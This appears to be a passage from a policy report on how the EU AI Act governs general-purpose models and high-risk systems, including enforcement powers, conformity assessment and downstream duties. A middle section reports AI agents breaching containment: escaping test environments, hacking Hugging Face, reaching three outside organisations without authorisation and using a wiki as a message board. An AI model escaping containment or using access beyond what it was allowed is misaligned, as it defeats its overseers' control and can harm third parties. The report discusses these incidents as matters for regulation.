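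Only a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would create a presumption of conformity. None seems to exist yet for general-purpose models, because the standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk systems. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) that the AI Office expects providers either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way.

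### Whether anyone must approve a model before release

Nothing in Chapter V of the AI Act requires a provider to wait for a decision by the Commission, a national authority or an independent body before releasing a general-purpose model.

Chapter V does not require a provider to get approval before releasing a model. A provider that notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk can release it without waiting for an answer, and there is no waiting period like the one in US merger law. When the Commission rules on a rebuttal, it decides which duties apply, not whether the model may go on sale. The AI Office does not have to accept the model report, which may arrive after the release.

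The Commission can stop a release. Its July 2026 regulation on evaluations and proceedings, which took effect on 10 August, allows urgent interim measures against a provider before formal proceedings begin. These can include keeping a model off the market, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission must see a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and must have made a preliminary finding that the provider broke that Act.

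*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, a provider can release a model without the Commission's approval, whereas a new airliner stays on the ground until the FAA approves it. To block a release, the Commission would have to learn of a problem, gather enough evidence for a preliminary finding and act before the release date, which the provider chooses.

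### The Commission's powers and their use so far

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), published on a German trade site, summarises the four articles the Commission relies on for most of its enforcement. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 lets it order a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and lets it restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue before it issues an order, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding.

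Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving false or misleading answers to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model.

The July 2026 regulation gives the Commission unusually deep powers to evaluate models. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. When it chooses outside experts, it has to consider whether they have had a contract with that provider or any other in the previous 12 months.

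Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. With so few staff, the Commission will probably have to choose a few models to examine closely and rely on providers' documents for the rest.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, to more than 30 providers. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Cornelißen noted that most of the requests went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

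Meanwhile, the Commission had to deal with a series of accidents that were more urgent. Over the summer an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in October by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

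The Commission has since confirmed those requests. It asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. Members of the Scientific Panel contributed questions, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November.

According to Soares, OpenAI models got out of a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the incident report that the Act required. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI did report another incident, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, declined to disclose when that report had arrived, so outsiders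 cannot tell whether it was prompt.

On 11 September Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By early December no such order, and no fine, had become public. So far the Commission has enforced the rules by asking questions, and it is too early to tell how it will respond to unsatisfactory answers.

### Models that their developers have not released

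The accidents happened during testing, and it is unclear how far the Act covers tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a model before anyone places it on the market. Yet Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and Article 52 can require notification before training has finished.

The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less certain. The AI Act is product legislation built on concepts such as "placing on the market", and Gori saw no consensus on how the AI Office could use its powers over a model that has not reached the market.

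The two provisions are consistent if a company that releases a model, or intends to, must also address the risks that arose during its development. The Commission's 2025 answers take roughly this view. They also treat different stages of a model's development as one model, so tests of an updated version could count as tests of a model already on the market, and the exclusion would not apply. This reading helps the Commission deal with companies that release frequent updates, but it helps less with an entirely new model that escapes before its developer has decided whether to sell it.

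Even where the Act applies, its strongest powers are poorly suited to accidents during testing. A recall removes a product from customers, and a model in testing has no customers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also warned that a provider could respond to an order by saying it had shut down the model and moved to another. An order to reduce the risk would be more useful. Pandit suggested that such an order could restrict a model's internet access until the provider had fixed the problem.

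A developer may also use a finished model inside the company without ever selling it. It might have the model write software, run experiments or help to train the next one. Recital 97 addresses this situation. A provider that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, has in effect placed the model on the market. The recital makes an exception for internal use if three conditions hold:

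- The internal work is not essential for providing a product or service to others.
- It does not affect people's rights.
- The model does not have systemic risk.

All three conditions must hold, so a model in the upper class can never qualify. On this reading, a company that trained a model with 10^26 operations and used it only for its own research would have to meet every obligation in Article 55. This makes sense as policy because a very capable model can cause harm even when it is used only inside a company, as the 2026 accidents showed.

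There is a serious argument that the Act places no duties on a company that uses its model only internally. The rule about internal use appears only in a recital, which cannot create a duty. The Act's articles define placing on the market as first making a model available on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company that keeps a model to itself does not supply it to anyone. If its staff and computers are in California, its link to the EU market is weaker still, and it could describe the internal work as research and development, which Article 2(8) excludes.

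The Commission's position looks strongest when the internal work supports something the company sells in Europe. In its answers on the guidelines, the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it in processes essential to a product or service for others. A model that filters another model's answers for European customers would probably meet that test. One that only helps researchers design its successor might not, and a court could rule either way.

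### A protein model outside the upper class

The 10^25 threshold is aimed at large models that can do many things. Smaller, more specialised models can also be dangerous, and one group of researchers argues that the Act currently misses them.

ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, takes part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or a description of its function, and fills in what is missing. Scientists can use it to design new proteins for medicine. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download, while the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through an API with safety filters.

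*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's abilities with seven steps required to carry out a biological attack. It concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing a pathogen and turning it into a weapon. These are subjective judgements based on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and the paper acknowledges that other researchers doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real danger.

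The Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class only if it is a general-purpose model. The guidelines normally require such a model to be able to generate language, which Qureshi and colleagues conclude from the context means human language. The guidelines also list examples of models that are too narrow, including models for playing chess and for simulating weather or physical systems. ESM3 resembles these more than it resembles a chatbot, so it appears to fall outside Chapter V altogether, however dangerous it might be.

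The Act can also be read more broadly. Its definition of a general-purpose model does not mention language, and it leaves open whether a model can be general within a single field such as protein biology. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data without human labels, should count as general. ESM3's smallest version is just over that size. Annex XIII also lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider when designating a model, but this does not settle the question because large language models can process such sequences too.

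The paper overstates the computation for the smallest version. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 operations and concludes that even this version is well above the guidelines' 10^23. But applying the rule of thumb to the paper's own 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens gives only about 6.5 × 10^21, roughly 165 times less. The paper's figure almost certainly belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters, for which the same rule gives about 4.5 × 10^23 for a single pass through the data.

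The smallest version probably fails the guidelines' test for computation as well as the one for language. This makes the gap wider than Qureshi and colleagues suggest, because the version that anyone can download and run without filters is also the furthest below both thresholds.

They propose that the Commission interpret "generality" more broadly, designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk and then revise its guidelines to match. This would not need new legislation, though EvolutionaryScale could challenge the decision in court. Treating ESM3 as an ordinary general-purpose model would achieve little, since the basic duties concern documentation and copyright rather than weapons. Amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose would be more reliable but slower. Neither change would retrieve copies of the smallest version that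 people have already downloaded.

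## What the EU requires of high-risk systems and those who use them

The EU's duties for model providers depend mainly on what a model can do and how much computation went into it, while its heaviest duties for AI systems depend on the use the provider intends. Chapter III of the AI Act sets these heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. They apply to the companies that provide the systems and to deployers, the organisations that use them in their work.

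In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, so a company can still sell a high-risk system today without meeting them.

To see how the rules are meant to work, suppose a company sells a hospital triage program built on a general-purpose model, which the company accesses through another developer's API. The program reads a nurse's first notes and the pulse, temperature and blood pressure of each patient arriving in the emergency department, then assigns the patient one of five levels of urgency.

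### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk either because of its role in a regulated product or because its use appears on a list.

Under the product route, a system is high-risk only if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. In both cases, the safety law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex I includes laws on medical devices, lifts, toys, cars and aircraft.

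The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use household heating to explain what a safety component is. A program that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could cause a carbon monoxide leak. A program that only adjusts the heating schedule to a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would mean a cold house or a higher bill. The Omnibus has since added a similar distinction to Article 6.

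The listed-use route runs through Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only particular uses within each area count. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas, but a new area would need new legislation.

Annex III lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" alongside systems that classify emergency calls or dispatch ambulances, as quoted in EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*. The triage program is therefore high-risk. According to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, the entry does not cover tools that manage appointments, identify patients or transcribe emergency calls.

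The program probably also qualifies through the product route. EU medical-device law covers software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and it usually requires a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a state, to assess such software. This overlap determines who will check the program.

### Why a very capable system can stay outside

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A system that can do weeks of scientific research on its own is not high-risk if its provider offers it only for a use that neither annex covers. A small program that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk because Annex III lists that use.

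This gives providers some control over how their systems are classified, which the Commission tries to limit in its draft. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promoted such uses. Under the draft, the provider of a general chatbot would have to clearly exclude triage, recruitment and the other listed uses in all its materials, or meet the duties for high-risk systems. A court might not accept such a broad reading of "intended".

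Under the draft, a system also stays in the high-risk class when a person makes the final decision, because this does not change what the system is for. If a provider splits a product into smaller modules that together influence a decision in a listed use, the Commission treats them as one system. It applies the same approach to AI agents that work together.

The guidelines are not binding. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. It took comments until 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

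### The exemption for narrow tasks

A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
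- It does preparatory work for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically uses personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their health. The triage company therefore could not claim the exemption, even if it described the urgency score as only preparation for the nurse's decision.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must write down their reasons before release and enter the system in an EU database, and a national authority can ask for the reasons later. A small difference in what a system does can change its classification. In one of its health-care examples, the Commission treats a public system that invites people to cancer screening as high-risk if it also evaluates their eligibility. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care may fall outside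 that listed use.

### What the provider must build and document

Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 adds requirements for its provider. The amended text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the changes marked, contains few numbers. The provider chooses most of the measurements and limits in light of the system's purpose and the state of the art.

*Risk management* comes first and continues while the system is in use. The triage company must identify how its program could harm patients in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The program might mistake a heart attack for indigestion, or a hospital might use a program designed for adults on children. The company must remove or reduce such risks through design where it can, then add safeguards, then give hospitals information and, where appropriate, training.

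Before release, the provider must test the program against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has set in advance. It might decide, for example, that the program may underrate the urgency of at most one in 500 patients who need immediate care. The Act sets no such figure and requires only that the provider judge the remaining risk acceptable.

The rules on *data* require training, validation and test sets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the place and setting where the system will be used. Records from a large city hospital, for example, might be unsuitable for a system used in a rural hospital with older patients. The company must look for biases that could endanger patients or lead to discrimination. If it cannot find them in any other way, it may process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, under strict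 safeguards.

The company must complete its *technical documentation* before release and keep it for ten years after. The program must also produce *logs* automatically so that investigators can later reconstruct what it did. If a patient dies after a long wait, investigators might use the logs to find which score the program gave and when.

The *instructions for use* tell the hospital what the program is for, how accurate it is and when that accuracy may drop. Where appropriate, they also cover how well it works for particular groups of patients.

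*Human oversight* requires the company to design the program so that a nurse can understand its limits, override a score and stop it safely. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A nurse assessing forty patients in a night may accept every score unless the screen gives a reason to pause.

The program must also reach an appropriate level of *accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity*. This includes resistance to AI-specific attacks, such as tampering with training data or adding text to a patient's notes to manipulate the model's score.

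Finally, the company needs a *quality management system*, a set of written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reports and product changes. The system must also cover which managers are responsible for what. Small companies can meet this duty more simply. A medical-device maker already has such a system, so it can add the AI requirements to it and keep a single technical file for both laws.

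### Who checks the system before release

The provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether a system meets these requirements, before releasing the system. But in most of the listed areas, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Maximum length of certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Provider or notified body, as the provider chooses | Four years, if a notified body issues one |
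| Biometrics, where standards are missing or only partly applied | Notified body | Four years |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | Provider | No certificate |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | Five years |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the product law requires | Set by the product law |

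A provider that assesses itself checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It does not have to show this documentation to any outsider before releasing the system.

Notified bodies are often private companies. They must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and may not sell consultancy in the field. When one assesses a system under the AI Act's own procedure, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can inspect the data and demand more tests. If nothing else settles a question, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. The triage company could not provide that access alone, because the parameters are on another developer's computers.

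Where the law requires a notified body, the provider needs that body's prior approval to release the system lawfully. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place.

Who assesses the triage program depends on why it is high-risk. If it were high-risk only because of Annex III, the company could assess it alone. But a system that also falls under a product law in Section A follows that law's procedure, so a notified body for medical devices would normally have to approve the program and check the AI requirements at the same time. A program that decides which ambulance to send first is listed in the same entry of Annex III. If it is not a medical device, its provider assesses it alone, even though a mistake could be just as deadly.

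The product route does not always require an outside assessor either. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has fully applied harmonised standards. The manufacturer can then also assess the AI inside, as long as it has applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the legislators' explanation that a high-risk component does not by itself subject a product to third-party assessment.

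The EU is to build the AI requirements for products in Section B into the laws for each sector, because most of the AI Act does not apply to these products directly. An AI system in an airliner will therefore go through aviation certification. The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the seven areas where providers now assess themselves. It would have to consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies, which is already a concern. Under certain conditions, bodies that already assess products under Section A may check AI systems for 18 months without a separate designation under the AI Act, but they must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. This deadline is about six months before the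 product duties start, so the arrangement mainly helps manufacturers that want an early assessment.

An authority can also temporarily allow a system onto its national market before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. It must first conclude that the system meets the requirements.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A notified body can renew a certificate after reassessing the system, and can suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer complies. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment at once, whether a notified body or the provider did the first one.

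Article 3, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), defines a modification as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the intended purpose. Extending the triage company's program from adults to children would change its intended purpose. Replacing the underlying model with a newer one could shift the error rates in ways that earlier tests did not cover, so the program would probably need a new assessment then too. Even a new system prompt could be a substantial modification if it made the program much less cautious.

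When a system keeps learning after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider described them and their effect on performance in the first assessment. The triage company, for example, might state that it will retrain the program every three months on new records and keep the rate of dangerous errors below its original limit. This rule gives companies a reason to describe future updates broadly, so assessors will have to decide how broad a description they can accept.

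### Marking and registration

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for the system's compliance. It then adds the CE marking found on many European products. For software, the marking can be digital. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. A CE marking without this number does not show that anyone other than the provider examined the system.

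Providers of most systems in Annex III must also register them in an EU database before release. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a non-public section, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. Registration gives the authorities a list of systems on the market, but providers do not have to wait for anyone to accept the entry.

After releasing a system, the provider must still monitor how it performs, report serious incidents, and correct, withdraw or recall the system if it does not comply.

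### What the hospital must do

The hospital that uses the triage program is its deployer. Under Article 26, it must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior nurse who isn't allowed to overrule the score would not meet this requirement. If the hospital controls the program's input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative.

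The hospital must also monitor the program in use. If staff have reason to think the program may endanger patients even when used as instructed, the hospital must stop using it and inform the provider and the national authority. It must report serious incidents immediately and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Before it starts using the program, it must tell the affected workers and their representatives. It must also inform patients that the program plays a part in decisions about them.

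Some deployers must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* under Article 27 before they first use a system listed in Annex III. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

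In the assessment, the hospital describes how, how often and for how long it will use the program, and which groups of patients the program may affect. It then sets out the specific risks to those groups. For patients who do not speak the local language, for example, the nurse's notes may be shorter and the scores less reliable. The hospital also describes how people will oversee the program and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how patients can complain. In similar cases, the hospital can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

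The hospital sends the results to the national authority on a form that the AI Office is to design. Article 27 does not give the authority a deadline to respond or require it to agree, so the hospital can start using the program once it has submitted the form.

### Whether a deployer needs permission

In general, a deployer does not need permission to use a high-risk system. The hospital needs a compliant product, trained staff and, in many cases, a completed assessment, but nobody issues it the equivalent of an airline's operator certificate. A public hospital must also register its use of the program and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database, though it can check the database itself.

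Police use of facial recognition and similar technology is the main exception. The Act generally bans the police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, but it lets member states allow this for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In urgent cases the police can start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

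The rule for searching recorded footage is looser. When the police look for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for a first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime.

These authorisations are more like search warrants than licences. The judge decides whether a particular search is necessary and proportionate, not whether a police force is competent to run such systems in general.

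### Why legislators postponed the duties

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. The Omnibus delayed the first by 16 months and the second by 12, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It took effect only six days before the duties for listed uses would have started. The negotiators had expected to agree in late April but still disagreed about the product laws in Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

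The legislators' main reason was that the standards bodies were late with the technical standards and member states were late in setting up their authorities and assessment arrangements. These delays were a real problem, especially for providers of biometric systems. Without harmonised standards or common specifications, these providers have to use a notified body, and if too few exist, they may be unable to sell a system that meets every requirement.

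Digital-rights groups saw the Commission's wider package of amendments to digital law as a retreat from protecting fundamental rights. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities expressed concern about the delay and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as those on transparency. Missing standards are a weaker reason to postpone duties that need little technical guidance. For example, a hospital does not need a European standard to tell patients that it uses a triage program, or to give a nurse the authority to overrule it.

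### What applies in December 2026

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers (Articles 6 to 27). The articles on conformity assessment and registration come later in the chapter, and the recital on the new dates does not mention them. But they apply only to high-risk systems, so they have little practical effect until the rules defining that class apply.

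Some system-level rules already apply. The Act has banned practices such as social scoring since February 2025, and AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent since 2 December 2026. The same article requires police to get advance authorisation for real-time identification. Chatbots must make clear that they are not human unless this is obvious, and deployers must label deepfakes. The triage company must also comply with medical-device law, including any notified-body assessment that law requires, but nobody yet has to check the program against the AI Act's requirements on data, logging or human oversight.

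The EU's two-tier regime is therefore only partly in operation. Both tiers are in the statute, and the Commission can already enforce the duties for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, the EU has no experience yet of how well self-assessment works, how strict notified bodies will be or whether deployers will take their assessments seriously. Any claim that the EU proves the two tiers work together is based on the text of the law.

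Many systems will stay outside the rules for a while after the new dates. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities get less relief. The Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the Omnibus, give 2 August 2030 as the final date for those systems to comply.

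A triage company that made its first sale to a private hospital in November 2027 could in principle sell the same version under the exemption for years. It would lose the exemption with its first significant redesign, which may come soon because developers in this field replace their models every few months. But a company that wanted to keep the exemption would have a reason to delay improvements, including ones that would make the program safer.

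## How duties and information pass from model to system

A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model is responsible for a component it did not make and often cannot inspect. The AI Act entitles the company to documents about the model, which model providers must already provide. Article 25 also requires a written agreement with the supplier, but the Digital Omnibus postponed that article along with the other high-risk duties, so suppliers do not have to sign one yet.

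### The documents a model provider must hand over

Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, the types of system it can go into, its acceptable-use policy, its licence, its architecture and number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs. The provider must also explain what downstream providers need to integrate the model, and describe the type and origin of the training data and how it was selected.

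The model provider must offer these documents without being asked and keep them up to date, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Annex XII does not list test results among the information that providers must give customers. A customer will learn how much text a model accepts at once, but not necessarily how often it misreads a table or whether it treats two CVs differently when only the names differ. The general wording of Article 53 may require more than the annex, but the article also protects trade secrets, which gives providers a reason to keep the documents short.

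A downstream provider that receives too little information from a model provider can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. It must describe the facts and explain which provisions it thinks the model provider has broken. Article 89 sets no deadline for a reply and does not oblige the office to open a case. A small company may also hesitate to report a supplier its whole product depends on.

### Written agreements with suppliers

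Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool, service or component must sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the system provider needs to comply fully with the Act. It can cover much more than Annex XII requires. For example, a model provider might agree to share test results or let the customer test a version without filters.

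The amendment adopted by the European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026) allows fines for breaking this rule. The maximum fine is the same as for most other breaches by system providers. For a large company, that is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence do not need an agreement, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that publishes its model's weights could therefore need an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk product on them, including companies it has never heard of. Article 25 does not explain how this would work. Developers may try to use the licence as the agreement.

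The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), an article in the law journal *SCRIPTed*, proposes that the office publish standard clauses like those companies use under EU privacy law. The clauses would require the model provider to supply the Annex XII information, warn customers of newly discovered risks and help fix them. Customers would have to follow the provider's instructions. Such clauses would mostly help small companies, which usually have to accept a large developer's terms as they stand.

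### When a new use creates a new provider

Suppose an employer subscribes to a general-purpose assistant, and its personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants. The assistant was not a high-risk system when the employer bought it, but ranking applicants is a high-risk use. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in this way becomes its provider. Just by writing a prompt, the employer would take on all of a provider's duties, including a conformity assessment.

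The company that made the assistant is no longer the provider of that system, but the amended Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate with the employer. The company must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

This duty disappears if the original company has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Companies that sell general-purpose assistants have a strong reason to specify this, because the exclusion keeps their own product out of the high-risk class under the Commission's draft guidelines. It also seems to release them from helping a customer who ignores it. The employer would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to meet them. That may deter careful employers, but if a careless one goes ahead, nobody will have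 the evidence to assess the system it uses on applicants.

Article 25(4) does not include the opt-out. A company that buys access to a model and builds its own recruitment product is the provider of a new system from the start, so it can still insist on a written agreement. But Article 25 does not force anyone to sell, so a model provider that wants to avoid the agreement can forbid recruitment uses in its terms.

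### When changing a model creates a new model provider

A company that modifies someone else's model may also become a model provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). The Commission assumes such a change if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

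The table applies this to Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute is well above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, and to a smaller hypothetical model. In both cases, a company fine-tunes the whole model on 200 million tokens. The figures use the earlier rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Smaller model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 8 billion |
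| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Computation for original training | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| One-third threshold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^22 |
| Computation for fine-tuning | 4.9 × 10^20 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Fine-tuning as a share of the threshold | about 1/26,000 | about 1/8,300 |

A company that fine-tunes a whole model in this way crosses the threshold only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is over 5 trillion tokens. Very few customers have that much data or could pay for the computation.

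If a customer does not know how much computation the original training took and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, this default is about a quarter of the threshold based on the actual figure, so a customer that lacks the figure faces a stricter test.

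A large modification could also move a model into the upper class. Suppose the original training took 8 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 3 × 10^24. The second company becomes a model provider because it added more than a third of the original computation. The Act counts cumulative computation, so the modified model, at 1.1 × 10^25 operations, would probably be presumed to carry systemic risk.

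The Commission requires the new provider to document only its changes and the new training data. The original provider remains responsible for the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the threshold applies to companies that modify another developer's model, not to a developer that retrains its own.

The one-third rule is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used to modify a model, not the effect of the modification. A company could use far less than a third of the original computation to train a systemic-risk model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then release it, and would normally owe no model-level duties. The Commission could still argue that such a change is significant, since it calls the threshold only indicative, but it writes in its FAQ that companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third.

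Teichmann calls for a threshold without taking account of the one the Commission had published a year earlier. The article suggests looking at how much the model's behaviour has changed, or whether the modifier has given it a high-risk use. The first test would catch a company that removes safeguards cheaply, but it would be harder to apply than the Commission's threshold because someone would have to decide how to measure behaviour. The second adds little, since a high-risk use already brings system-level duties.

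### A recruitment firm builds on another company's model

A hypothetical recruitment firm sells employers a program for ranking job applicants. The program uses another company's model, which is about the size of Llama 3.1 405B and is offered through an API. The firm fine-tunes the model on 100,000 past applications of about 2,000 tokens each, for a total of 200 million tokens, as in the table. The program is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The firm cannot use the exemption for narrow tasks because the program profiles people.

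*Choosing the model.* The model provider must give the firm the Annex XII documents. The firm should check that the provider's terms allow use in recruitment and that the provider has not excluded the EU market. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, model duties normally stay with the original developer unless it has explicitly ruled out distribution in the EU. If it has, the firm could become responsible for the model as well as the system.

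To fine-tune the model, the firm uses about 1/26,000 of the computation that would make it a model provider, so the firm owes no model-level duties. It does owe system-level duties concerning data. Past hiring decisions may reflect old prejudices, and the firm has to look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Model providers don't have to look for bias in their models, but since the Omnibus they too may process sensitive personal data to do so, if this is strictly necessary and they use the same safeguards.

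The firm's duties for the trillions of tokens in the original training data are less clear. Article 10 requires high-risk systems to use training data that meets its quality criteria, and it does not distinguish between original training and later fine-tuning. Read literally, it would make the firm vouch for data it has never seen. Under a more workable reading, the firm must examine its own data closely and use the model provider's description for the rest.

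The firm carries out its own conformity assessment, since recruitment is one of the areas where the Act does not require a notified body. The firm can use the model provider's documents as evidence, but they cover little of what the assessment requires.

| Requirement | What the firm can take from the model provider | What the firm must show itself |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Type, origin and selection of the original training data | Quality of the 100,000 applications and of its test data |
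| Accuracy | Intended tasks and general limitations | Error rates for the jobs and applicants the program covers |
| Bias | Test results, if the agreement includes them | Whether, for example, changing only the name on an application changes its rank |
| Cybersecurity | Protection of the model itself, if the agreement covers it | Resistance to attacks on the program, such as hidden instructions in a CV |
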